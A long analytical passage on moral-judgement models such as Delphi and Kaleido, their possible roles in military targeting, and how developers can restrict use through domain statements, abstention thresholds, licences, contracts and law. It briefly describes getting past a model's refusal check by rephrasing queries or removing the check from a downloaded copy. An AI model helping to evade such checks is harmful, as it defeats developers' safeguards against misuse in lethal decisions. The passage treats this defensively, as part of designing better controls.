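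Defence agencies have also supported civilian research on moral judgement. In their 2025 paper on Delphi, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge partial support from DARPA's MCS programme, through NIWC Pacific, and support from the Allen Institute for AI. They mention no military purpose. DARPA funds a lot of general computer science, so the grant alone is not evidence that anyone meant to use Delphi in war.

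Kaleido, the model that lists the values for and against an action, provides a more direct link. Ravichandran and colleagues adapted it to triage by having it rate how relevant an attribute is to each option and whether the option supports that attribute. The larger version matched the target 82.6 per cent of the time, the best result of any system they tested. On fairness it matched only 50 per cent of the time, no better than a model that does not use the target.

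They also tested whether models could be steered to match public opinion, which is the closest any of these projects came to using crowd-sourced labels. They told models to answer survey questions as, for example, a college graduate would, and compared the answers with poll data. For the largest model, steering raised average accuracy only from 58.6 to 58.8 per cent, so a single fact about someone's background seems to be a poor guide to their opinions.

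Kaleido learned from values that GPT-4 listed for situations in the public's queries to Delphi, not from crowd labels. DARPA-funded researchers later tested the model on military triage, although some of its training situations came from people who were curious about the Delphi website or trying to trick it.

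## Why crowd morality is a poor guide to the use of force

A moral-judgement model doesn't have to control a weapon to influence who dies. It could do so by four routes:

1. An officer asks the model whether a strike is acceptable.
2. A larger system uses the model's scores to filter or rank the options that an officer sees.
3. A manufacturer or an army presents a good benchmark score as proof that a weapon is ethical.
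4. A government cites the crowd's judgements to claim that the public agrees with a policy.

There seem to be no public reports of any of these happening with a crowd-trained moral-judgement model. Armed forces publish little about how they use software, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### How each route would work

An officer could have asked Delphi directly, without any engineering, by typing "shelling a farmhouse that snipers are using" into its website and receiving a short verdict. The closest reported case involves Claude, a general chatbot, inside an American targeting system, but no report suggests that anyone asked it whether a strike was right.

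A moral score is harder to notice when it is used inside a larger system. Suppose planning software drafts 40 ways to stop an enemy convoy, drops those that a moral-judgement model scores badly, and shows an officer the best five. The officer formally decides, but may never learn that one of the other 35 was to wait until the convoy had left the village. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, introducing a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, warn that AI may in this way change the "choice architecture" of military decisions, meaning which options people see, how information reaches them and how long they have to decide.

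The problem gets worse if software also writes the descriptions. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) argues that AI agents built on language models take over initiative and interpretation from people, which makes them incompatible with human judgement in lethal decisions. Such an agent might interpret a blurred image as a rocket launcher and pass the sentence "destroying a rocket launcher" to the moral-judgement model, which would then be judging the agent's guess. The closest documented work is the DARPA-funded test of Kaleido on triage, but that used written scenarios, not real patients.

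Benchmark scores appeal to weapons sellers because a claim such as "93 per cent ethical" is easy to present. But Delphi's score of 92.8 per cent came mostly from everyday situations. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, member states must determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". An average score isn't enough to determine this, because a weapon with an excellent average may still fail whenever children are nearby.

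Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* distinguishes a reliable system from an ethically correct one. For example, software that has learned to recognise hostile behaviour in cities can work exactly as designed in the countryside and still pick out innocent people, because the same behaviour may be ordinary there. Filler worries that decision-makers will mistake "certification for conscience". Giordano and Annett (2026) also warn in *Controlling Command* that AI's apparent precision and neutrality can hide moral disengagement. They think armed forces should authorise systems that give clear reasons for their actions. Delphi's "it's okay" would not meet that standard because it gives no reasons.

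Whether the public agrees with a policy depends heavily on the question asked. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, measured opposition in principle, for example by asking people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The paper notes that these questions are less suited to people whose opinion depends on results, such as how many civilians a weapon would spare. A minister who wanted public support for a weapon would have a reason to ask about results instead.

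Majorities can also approve of things that the law forbids. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran. A clear majority approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. A perfect model of these respondents would reproduce that approval, without any input from the Iranians who would be bombed.

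### What an attacker must check

Under the law of war, an attack's legality doesn't depend on public approval. Additional Protocol I sets out three main tests for legality. The United States hasn't joined the treaty, but it accepts that the basic rules bind it.

- **Distinction.** An attacker may aim only at fighters and military objectives. A building counts as a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time.
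- **Proportionality.** An attacker must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** An attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that keep civilian harm as low as possible, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

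An attack must pass all three tests. A proportionate strike can still be unlawful if the attacker ignored an equally effective way to carry it out with fewer deaths.

The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. A developer could try to approximate that standard by collecting judgements from a thousand experienced officers instead of Mechanical Turk workers. This would be a much better sample, and it could show an army which kinds of case its officers disagree about. But the result would still only describe what those officers think. If they had all grown used to accepting too many civilian deaths, the model would reproduce that error.

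### One sentence, two strikes

Suppose an army learns that the enemy keeps rockets in a warehouse at the edge of a town. A staff officer describes the plan to a moral-judgement model as "bombing a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets". That sentence fits both of these invented strikes:

| Fact the sentence leaves out | Strike A | Strike B |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the intelligence | Drone footage from an hour ago | A photograph from nine days ago |
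| Civilians nearby | None, as the street is empty at night | About 30 people in a queue at the bakery next door |
| Expected advantage | Destroys 40 rockets that the enemy will fire tonight | Destroys a few rockets that have no launcher |
| Alternatives | None before the rockets are fired | The same strike at 2 a.m., when the bakery is closed |

Under the principle of distinction, the warehouse is a military objective only while the rockets are there, because a warehouse is normally a civilian building. If there is a 10 per cent chance each day that the enemy moves the rockets, the chance that they remain after nine days is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. The attacker in strike B is therefore more likely than not to bomb an ordinary warehouse. In strike A, the footage leaves little doubt that the rockets are there.

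Proportionality is easy to judge in both cases. Strike A prevents a serious attack and should harm no civilians. Strike B has a 39 per cent chance of destroying rockets that nobody can launch, and it could kill many of the people in the queue. A mixture of the two, such as 40 working rockets and three people in the bakery, would be much harder to judge. Reasonable commanders might disagree about it, and a percentage from a crowd would measure how divided opinion was without settling whether three deaths were excessive.

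Strike B also fails the requirement to take precautions, and would even if the rockets were important, because the attacker could send a drone to look again and wait until 2 a.m. In strike A, waiting would mean letting the enemy fire.

Strike A is lawful and strike B is not, but a model given the same sentence for both has no basis for judging them differently, so its verdict will be wrong for one of them. Better training data would not prevent this error, and even a model with a perfect benchmark score would make it.

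A longer description from the officer might not help the model judge the strike. Four facts with two possible values each already give 16 versions of the strike, and real facts can have many more values. The Norm Bank's everyday situations offer a model few examples of how the age of a photograph changes the verdict on a bombing. The person who writes the description may also want the strike, and so have a reason to leave out the bakery.

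Adding detail to the description of a strike can't supply facts that nobody knows. The duty to take precautions includes a duty to look for those facts, so the correct response to strike B is to send the drone to gather them. Delphi could only give a verdict. A model that could output questions such as "How old is the photograph?" would be more useful, but a checklist could include the same questions with less risk of being mistaken for a moral authority.

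### The case for a machine check

Soldiers commit crimes partly because they are frightened, exhausted, angry or seeking revenge. Filler describes advocates who argue that a well-designed system would follow the law more consistently than people under such stress, and would refuse a forbidden action whatever had happened earlier. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* similarly raises the possibility that autonomous weapons might bring moral gains, and treats a ban as something the major powers would never have accepted.

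Filler is sceptical of machine morality but gives two arguments for using AI. A commander who rejects a more discriminating tool to avoid blame accepts deaths they could have prevented. Software can also record the information it used and the options it ruled out, which can help hold the commander to account.

The most defensible design is a check that can block a strike but never order one, like Arkin's ethical governor. Suppose officers receive 100 proposals for unlawful strikes and reject 70, so that 30 go ahead. A check that catches 60 per cent of those 30 would reduce the number to 12. If the officers become less careful because of the check and reject only 20 proposals, 32 strikes would go ahead, slightly more than without the check. The check would do harm only if they rejected fewer than 25, a large drop from 70, which supports the case for using one.

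However, this arithmetic holds only if the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the officers'. If the machine and the officers all rely on the same nine-day-old photograph, the machine may catch none of the 30. A check that wrongly blocks lawful strikes can also lead to deaths, for example when troops under fire need help.

Crowd labels would add little to a system that checks military strikes against a set of rules. A list of hospitals, a limit on how old intelligence can be and a rule against firing when civilians are within the blast radius would all come from the law or from military orders.

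### Replies about judgement and responsibility

Filler replies that the advocates mistake consistency for morality. Although a machine doesn't seek revenge, it can't recognise mercy. The philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who declined to shoot an enemy they had caught bathing. The law allowed them to shoot, so a system that applied it perfectly would have permitted the shot every time.

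Consistency also multiplies errors, because software that misreads a gesture will do so everywhere an army has installed it, whereas a tired soldier who misreads it makes one mistake. This is less of a problem if somebody notices quickly, because a developer can correct every copy at once.

Filler compares an officer who delegates to software with a ship's captain who loses her command because her crew caused a collision while she was asleep. The captain did nothing herself, but she was responsible for how the ship ran. Filler argues that the officer is likewise responsible, so any gap in accountability comes from institutions that choose not to enforce it. The danger is that confidence scores and procedures act as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that violence was technically authorised and not really theirs. A crowd-trained model would be well suited to this because it seems to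 offer both the approval of thousands of people and the authority of a machine.

In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. On this account, responsibility is a relation between people, in which the person who uses force must see the people it is used against as human beings and answer to them. Schwarz thinks that work on "responsible AI" focuses too much on whether a system complies with the law, because not everything lawful is ethical. Schwarz's earlier essay *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) warns that the erosion of ethics in war may spread to public life.

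If Schwarz is right, no improvement to a moral-judgement model could make it responsible for a strike. The crowdworkers made no pledge to the people in the bakery queue, and the model can't make one. A commander could still consult software and answer to those people for the strike, but couldn't do so by saying that the model approved it.

Filler would let commanders exercise control in advance by limiting how a system may act and what kinds of target it may engage. But it also holds that a commander may not use a system whose behaviour they can't reliably foresee. Nobody could set sensible limits for a weapon that depended on judgements as erratic as Delphi's on drum practice.

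### Maven and the Minab school strike

A strike in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled system, Maven, helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. No report links a moral-judgement model to the Minab strike, so the strike is relevant here only as a disputed case of reliance on a decision aid.

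The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. US officials cited in press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

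These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because software can work as its maker intended while people trust its output too much or the data behind it are years out of date. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders can't tell how much the AI contributed or whether the strike would have happened without it.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, so each check can take longer than that, but even a 1 per cent error rate would mean ten wrong targets a day. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, made a similar point about speed in Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd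 out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026).

If the reports of outdated intelligence are correct, a moral check on the wording of the plan would probably not have saved the children. Delphi would presumably classify bombing a school as wrong, as almost anybody would. But if the records listed the building as military, the sentence being checked would have described a military building.

### Rules on autonomous weapons

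Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. *Warfare* (2026) defines lethal autonomous weapons as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. On 21 November 2026, the convention's members ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The members will decide later whether it should be binding.

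Løvold (2026) describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". By 3:30 on the last morning, "elaborate" had replaced it and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The US favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision.

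The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had argued in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026) that governments need to make rules, regretted it. Three days after the conference, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put fighting beyond human control (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could agree on a treaty without Russia and the US, but it wouldn't bind two of the countries whose weapons matter most.

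The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would add some detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

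The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigns much of the testing to an office whose proposed budget the Pentagon had cut by two-thirds. It was only a committee draft, which Congress could still change or reject.

Meanwhile, the administration has been trying to speed up the military's use of AI. Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported a presidential order to do so in June. In the autumn, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had near-term deadlines for working out the details.

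A moral-judgement model used as a decision aid would fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, since an officer who reads "it's okay" and then orders a strike is a human who has intervened. The Senate draft covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons. If its record-keeping rule applied to a system that used a moral-judgement model to rank targets, the records would presumably have to include the model's scores, but it is hard to see what anyone could enter under "logic" for a model like Delphi.

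## How developers can limit the uses of a model

A developer can try to keep a moral-judgement model within its claimed domain by stating its limits, making it refuse some queries, controlling who gets a copy, and binding users through licences and contracts. Governments can add laws. These measures run roughly from weakest to strongest, although even a contract may not stop an army that badly wants the software.

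### Delphi's disclaimers

Delphi's developers limited its use from the start in their paper but not on the website. *Delphi* restricted the model and the demo to research in a paragraph on dual use. Nautilus quotes the paper's statement that neither was meant for "providing moral advice for people". Visitors to the site got a different impression. When asked about having an abortion, the demo answered "Delphi says: you should", according to *Can a machine learn morality?* (2021).

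Allen and Karlan write in their Carnegie Council essay that Delphi's website gained a disclaimer within days, followed by terms and conditions with three boxes that visitors had to tick before asking anything. Each answer came with a note that it was "automatically extrapolated from a survey of US crowd workers" and might be offensive. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues went further and ruled out using Delphi as a moral authority.

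The note about US crowd workers is the most useful of these because readers learn from it whose opinions the answer predicts. The warnings about offensive output are less helpful because a bad answer can be polite. Someone who asks whether to stop taking a medicine and reads "it's okay" has no reason to think that a warning about offensive language applies.

These notices did not change what the text box accepted. A visitor could tick all three boxes and then ask about a bombing. AI2 was still inviting such questions in its December 2021 newsletter, which described the model as judging any situation. According to GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong*, the institute added filters to correct the output rather than to reject questions. For example, version 1.0 judged it immoral to mash potatoes violently to feed one's children, but version 1.0.4 did not.

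A disclaimer on a web page is also lost when another program fetches only the answer. The third-party npm package took a phrase such as "Fighting a mummy" and returned only "It's wrong". A developer can partly prevent this by putting the limit in the answer itself, as in "most US crowdworkers would probably call this wrong". Another programmer could still remove that qualification, but would have to do so deliberately.

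Readers who see a disclaimer may still rely on the model's answer. In the trolley experiments, people followed advice that they knew came from ChatGPT.

### A model domain statement

A developer can at least make the limits specific. The statement below is for a model with Delphi's training data:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Population | The model predicts the judgements of US crowdworkers, mostly white and educated. They are not a representative sample of Americans or of any other public. |
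| Date | Most of the judgements date from November 2019 to May 2020. Test the model against new answers before using it to describe current opinion. |
| Language | Plain English, in one or two sentences. Idioms and long descriptions are unreliable. |
| Situations | Everyday conduct among friends, relatives, neighbours and colleagues, where a wrong answer would cause annoyance or embarrassment at worst. |
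| Permitted uses | Research on these workers' judgements, choosing between sentences in fiction, and flagging messages for a moderator who reads them. |
| Excluded uses | Advice to anyone on what to do. Decisions about a person's health, liberty, job, money or home. Any part in planning, ranking, approving or justifying the use of force. |

The first two items reflect Talat and colleagues' point that a model can at best imitate the people who supplied its data, at the time they supplied it. Jiang and colleagues similarly call Delphi a "neural snapshot" of its training data and warn against relying too heavily on old data as views change.

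The language limit reflects known errors with idioms. Delphi correctly rated riding on someone's coattails as wrong, but it rated "being all eyes and ears" as bad and telling someone to "break a leg" as rude. A user who isn't a native speaker might not realise that the model had misinterpreted an idiom.

The item on situations limits the stakes as well as the topic, because a case can be serious even when its topic seems harmless. Ignoring a friend's phone call is usually a matter of manners, but not if the friend has talked about suicide. Because the last item includes the word "justifying", it applies to a weapons maker that quotes the model's test score in a brochure without ever running the model.

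A developer should also publish the model's accuracy within this domain, measured on queries from real users. GeekWire reported that Delphi agreed with human norms 92.1 per cent of the time in the lab but only a little over 80 per cent "in the wild". The lower figure is more relevant to a user, though it doesn't separate high-stakes queries from the rest.

Some of the wording above is vague. A developer can measure how vague by, for example, giving five people the statement and 200 borderline queries and asking each person to mark which queries it allows. If they disagree about 60 of the queries, the developer needs to rewrite the statement or add examples. Software couldn't reliably enforce the original statement either, because nobody could say what the software should do with those 60 queries.

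A clear statement of a model's limits doesn't prevent misuse, but it removes the excuse that the limits were unclear. This matters if a court or a journalist later asks why a hospital used the model to decide on treatment. The statement also gives the developer a definition of those limits to build into the software.

### Refusing to answer

There are two common measures of a model that can abstain. Coverage is the share of queries it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

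coverage = answers given / queries received

selective risk = wrong answers / answers given

The simplest way for a model to abstain is to refuse to answer whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. For example, suppose a hypothetical model answers 1,000 queries. It has high confidence on 700 of them and gets 14 wrong, medium confidence on 200 and gets 30 wrong, and low confidence on 100 and gets 40 wrong.

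| The model answers | Coverage, % | Wrong answers | Selective risk, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 84 | 8.4 |
| High and medium confidence | 90 | 44 | 4.9 |
| High confidence only | 70 | 14 | 2.0 |

The developer can lower the error rate by having the model refuse more questions. A party game might answer everything, while a tool for moderators might answer only when confidence is high and leave the rest to people.

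A selective risk of 2 per cent means that 2 per cent of the answers the model gives differ from the crowd label. The share that are morally wrong may be higher or lower.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a query falls within its claimed domain. The model may give a low-confidence answer about reading a housemate's postcards, which is within the domain, because people disagree about it. It may give a high-confidence answer about a bombing, which is outside the domain, because the sentence contains the word "terrorist". A developer therefore needs a separate domain check, which might be a second model trained to recognise excluded subjects.

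Suppose a check for out-of-scope queries catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly refuses 5 per cent of other queries. If 100 of 10,000 queries from the public are out of scope, the check stops 95 of them but also refuses 495 of the 9,900 legitimate queries. More than four in five refusals are therefore mistakes, and users may well complain that the model is too cautious.

Now suppose an army connects the same model to its planning software, so that all 10,000 queries are out of scope. The check lets 500 through. If the model gets 7 per cent of legitimate queries wrong and 50 per cent of out-of-scope ones, the two cases compare as follows:

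| | 100 queries out of scope | All 10,000 out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope queries answered | 5 | 500 |
| Legitimate queries refused | 495 | 0 |
| Coverage, % | 94.1 | 5.0 |
| Selective risk, % | 7.0 | 50.0 |

The check is equally accurate in both cases, but in the army's case every answer that passes it is outside the domain, and half of those answers are wrong. A test on ordinary queries would not have revealed this, because it would have shown a selective risk of 7 per cent.

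Heavy use causes a similar problem. Delphi's website had received more than four million queries by July 2022. If 1 per cent of them were out of scope, this check would have let through about 2,000 out-of-scope queries and wrongly refused about 198,000 that were in scope.

A user can also rephrase a refused query. If each new wording had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of an answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and people learn which wordings work, as Delphi's visitors did. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch for patterns. If one customer's coverage falls from 94 to 5 per cent, that is strong evidence that the customer is using the model for something else, and the developer can close the account.

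Someone who has a copy of the model can simply remove the check. Technical limits therefore depend heavily on who has a copy.

### Who gets a copy

In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as open-source and state that the code, the models and the Norm Bank are all "publicly available", but only the code is open to everyone. People have to request the Norm Bank and the trained model through their repository. According to the paper's data section, the request form for the Norm Bank limits the data to research and helps to track its use.

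The actual access terms are stricter than the word "public" suggests, which benefits the public. Asking for a name and a purpose keeps out casual users and gives the developers a chance to refuse a weapons company. It would help if they also published how they decide, because neither the paper nor the repository explains who would be turned down.

Restricting a model to research is also a weak limit on military use, because armed forces do a lot of research. Kaleido's developers restricted it to research too, and the DARPA-funded team that tested it on battlefield triage was doing research. A developer who wants to keep a model out of military projects has to exclude military use explicitly.

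Gated access also can't stop a well-funded organisation from building its own version. The training code is public, the Norm Bank was built from existing datasets, and training takes three days, which a defence contractor could easily manage.

A developer could release nothing at all. Talat and colleagues advise researchers not to assume a future in which technology must depend on automated moral judgements and people are no longer involved, though they don't propose a ban. But keeping a model private prevents the public from testing it. Members of the public found many of Delphi's worst mistakes, and their queries became the training data for Delphi+. A website that runs the model for visitors without giving them a copy is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer checks how people use it.

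### Licences and released weights

A developer that releases a model can use the licence to restrict what it is used for. An ordinary open-source licence can't do this, because the standard definition of open source rules out restrictions on fields of use. Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) were written to include such restrictions. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022. The licence prohibited using BLOOM to give medical advice, among other things, and anyone who passed on the model had to pass on the restrictions too.

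The Allen Institute for AI introduced its ImpACT licences in 2023. Their terms depend on how risky the institute considers a model or dataset. Under these licences, the institute asks people who build on the model or dataset to report publicly what they have made and what it is for. Such reports could help the developer of a moral-judgement model discover unexpected uses, if people file them honestly.

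Ai2 also has general rules for its tools. Its *Responsible use guidelines* (2024) prohibit feeding outputs into larger decision-making systems that will influence actions or policies "without a human in the loop". This is a good rule for a model like Delphi, whose scores are easy to plug into other software. But the planning software in the earlier convoy example meets this requirement even though the officer in the loop never sees most of the options.

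The guidelines prohibit threatening or inciting violence but have no clause about military use. They also exempt anything done solely for scientific research and development. A contractor still developing a targeting tool might argue that this exemption covered its work.

Ai2 reserves the right to end a user's access, which works for a website or an online service but is much less effective once people have downloaded the model's weights (its parameters). A downloaded copy runs without an internet connection and sends no records back. Its owner can retrain it, merge it with another model or give it to somebody else. The developer can sue for breach of the licence only if it finds out, and a breach in a classified military project would be very hard to discover. Changing the rules later doesn't help either, because under the guidelines changes don't apply to tools people have already accessed.

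In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) describe a released model that ended up in military software. Palantir demonstrated a battlefield assistant that generated possible courses of action using live data and an adapted version of a language model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict, and they note that nothing prevents other contractors, states or armed groups from using released models in this way.

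They propose hiding a watermark in a model's weights so that investigators could trace an adapted copy to its original developer. They knew of no such watermarks at the time but saw no obvious technical barrier to making one that would survive retraining. However, an investigator would need access to the copy, which is conceivable after a raid on a terrorist group but much less so when the investigator's own government is using it.

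### Usage policies and the Anthropic dispute

Companies that run large models as a service can enforce rules more easily, because they control access and can see at least some of the use. But developers write these rules themselves and can change them. OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when it removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Meta prohibited military use of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it made an exception for US government agencies and their defence contractors. In February 2025 Google dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

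A signed contract is harder to change because both sides must agree to the change. In early 2026 the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the company could not "in good conscience" accept the demand.

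The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The dispute was therefore more about who could set the limits than about what the department planned to do.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can stop defence contractors from using a supplier. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within a day. Anthropic sued on 9 March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate law.

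Anthropic could refuse to change its terms, but it couldn't stop the department from finding another supplier or punishing it for refusing. A university laboratory with one grant from a defence agency would be far less able to resist. The lab would be in a better position if it settled the limits before taking the money, because it could walk away more easily then.

The dispute also shows how narrow such limits can be. Neither of Anthropic's exceptions would cover an officer who asks a model whether a strike is acceptable, because a person still gives the order. The domain statement above excludes this use because it covers approving and ranking as well as firing. A contract for a moral-judgement model would need similar wording. It would also need to let the developer inspect the customer's records, because the developer could not otherwise know whether the customer had complied.

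### The military exclusion in EU law

Legislation could bind customers as well as developers, and Jiang and colleagues support regulation to prevent the misuse of models like Delphi. But the European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law of this kind, does not cover exclusively military use. Trusilo and Danks quote a draft that excluded systems "exclusively developed or used for military purposes". The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, excludes AI systems to the extent that they serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" (Article 2(3)).

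The last phrase matters for a civilian model. Suppose a company sells a moral-judgement model to moderators of online forums, and an army uses an identical copy only to rank targets. The Act can apply to the moderators' copy but not to the army's, although a mistake by the army's copy could kill someone. If the army later used its copy to screen civilian job applicants, the Act would cover that use.

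The EU justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains the responsibility of its member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for military AI. This division is coherent, but governments have not agreed on binding international rules for autonomous weapons, and such rules might not cover a decision aid anyway. The law of war still applies to the attack itself, but it constrains the commander and doesn't require a developer in another country to make the model refuse requests or to log its use.

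### Responsibility for foreseeable uses

Trusilo and Danks argue that a developer can be responsible when an army uses its civilian model against its wishes, because moral responsibility depends on what a person could reasonably have foreseen, not only on what they intended. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. They contrast this with a secret machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. You wouldn't be to blame for a death, because you couldn't have known that your breathing would cause it.

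Armed forces and other groups already use commercial drones, facial recognition and language models in conflicts, so developers of civilian AI can foresee that somebody will try to use their models in the same way. Developers therefore arguably have some responsibility for the harm from the outset, but they can reduce that responsibility by taking steps to make the harm less likely.

Delphi's release paper listed firing weapons among the decisions that machines might make, so its developers had at least considered the connection to weapons. They had also seen how readily the public asked about killing. The steps they took, including research-only terms and controls on copies of the model, count in their favour on this account.

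Trusilo and Danks argue that AI developers differ from hammer manufacturers, whom we don't blame when somebody uses a hammer as a weapon. Their first reason is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, can improve almost any other tool, from missile design to the coordination of an attack. This seems true of general models but less so of Delphi, which judges one-line situations. Their second reason is better: some misuses take much more effort than others, and a developer can often increase that effort. For example, a developer can make a model that refuses questions about air strikes, while a hammer manufacturer has no similar way to prevent attacks.

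The argument may also be too broad. If almost every civilian AI system has foreseeable uses in conflict, we can't use foreseeability alone to decide which developers should do more than the rest. It would help to ask how specific the risk is. The maker of a program that sorts holiday photos can foresee only in general terms that an army might use it. A developer whose model outputs "it's okay" in response to a description of a killing can foresee a particular misuse and say what would prevent it.

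Trusilo and Danks recommend the watermarks described above, capability tests, and monitoring with a way to report misuse to governments. Their tests would compare how well novices and experts perform with the system, for example by having students and experienced commanders plan an operation. This would show whether a model makes an untrained person more dangerous. A moral-judgement model is more likely to reassure someone who should have had doubts, so it needs a different test. A developer could give two groups of officers the same strike plans, one group with the model's verdicts and one without, then count how many unlawful plans each group approves.

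They dismiss privacy objections to monitoring as an attempt to avoid responsibility, given that companies already make money from user data. That dismissal is too hasty for this kind of model, because people ask it about affairs, abortions and relatives who have broken the law, and a log of their questions could seriously harm them if it leaked or reached the police. A developer can reduce the danger by keeping only a count of refusals for each account and reading the questions only when the count is unusual.

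The most serious objection is that developers can't police their customers, let alone states, and this is largely true. A small laboratory can't inspect an air force's computers, and a government can train its own model or pressure the developer, as Anthropic found. Trusilo and Danks are more optimistic about the technical feasibility of their proposals than about the politics.

A person can have a duty to take precautions even if they can't guarantee the result. A pharmacist can't watch customers take their medicine, but we still expect a clear label and a refusal to sell a dangerous quantity. Similarly, Delphi's developers wouldn't be to blame for everything a government might do with a stolen copy, but a developer would deserve blame for advertising a model for "any situation", giving the weights to anyone who asked, and then pointing to a disclaimer after an army had used them.

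Developers can also use precautions as an excuse. Trusilo and Danks write that their measures could "absolve" developers of some responsibility, and a company might treat them as a checklist to complete before selling to anyone. If its own monitoring then showed that a customer was using the model to rank targets, the company could not justify continuing the sale by pointing to its monitoring system.
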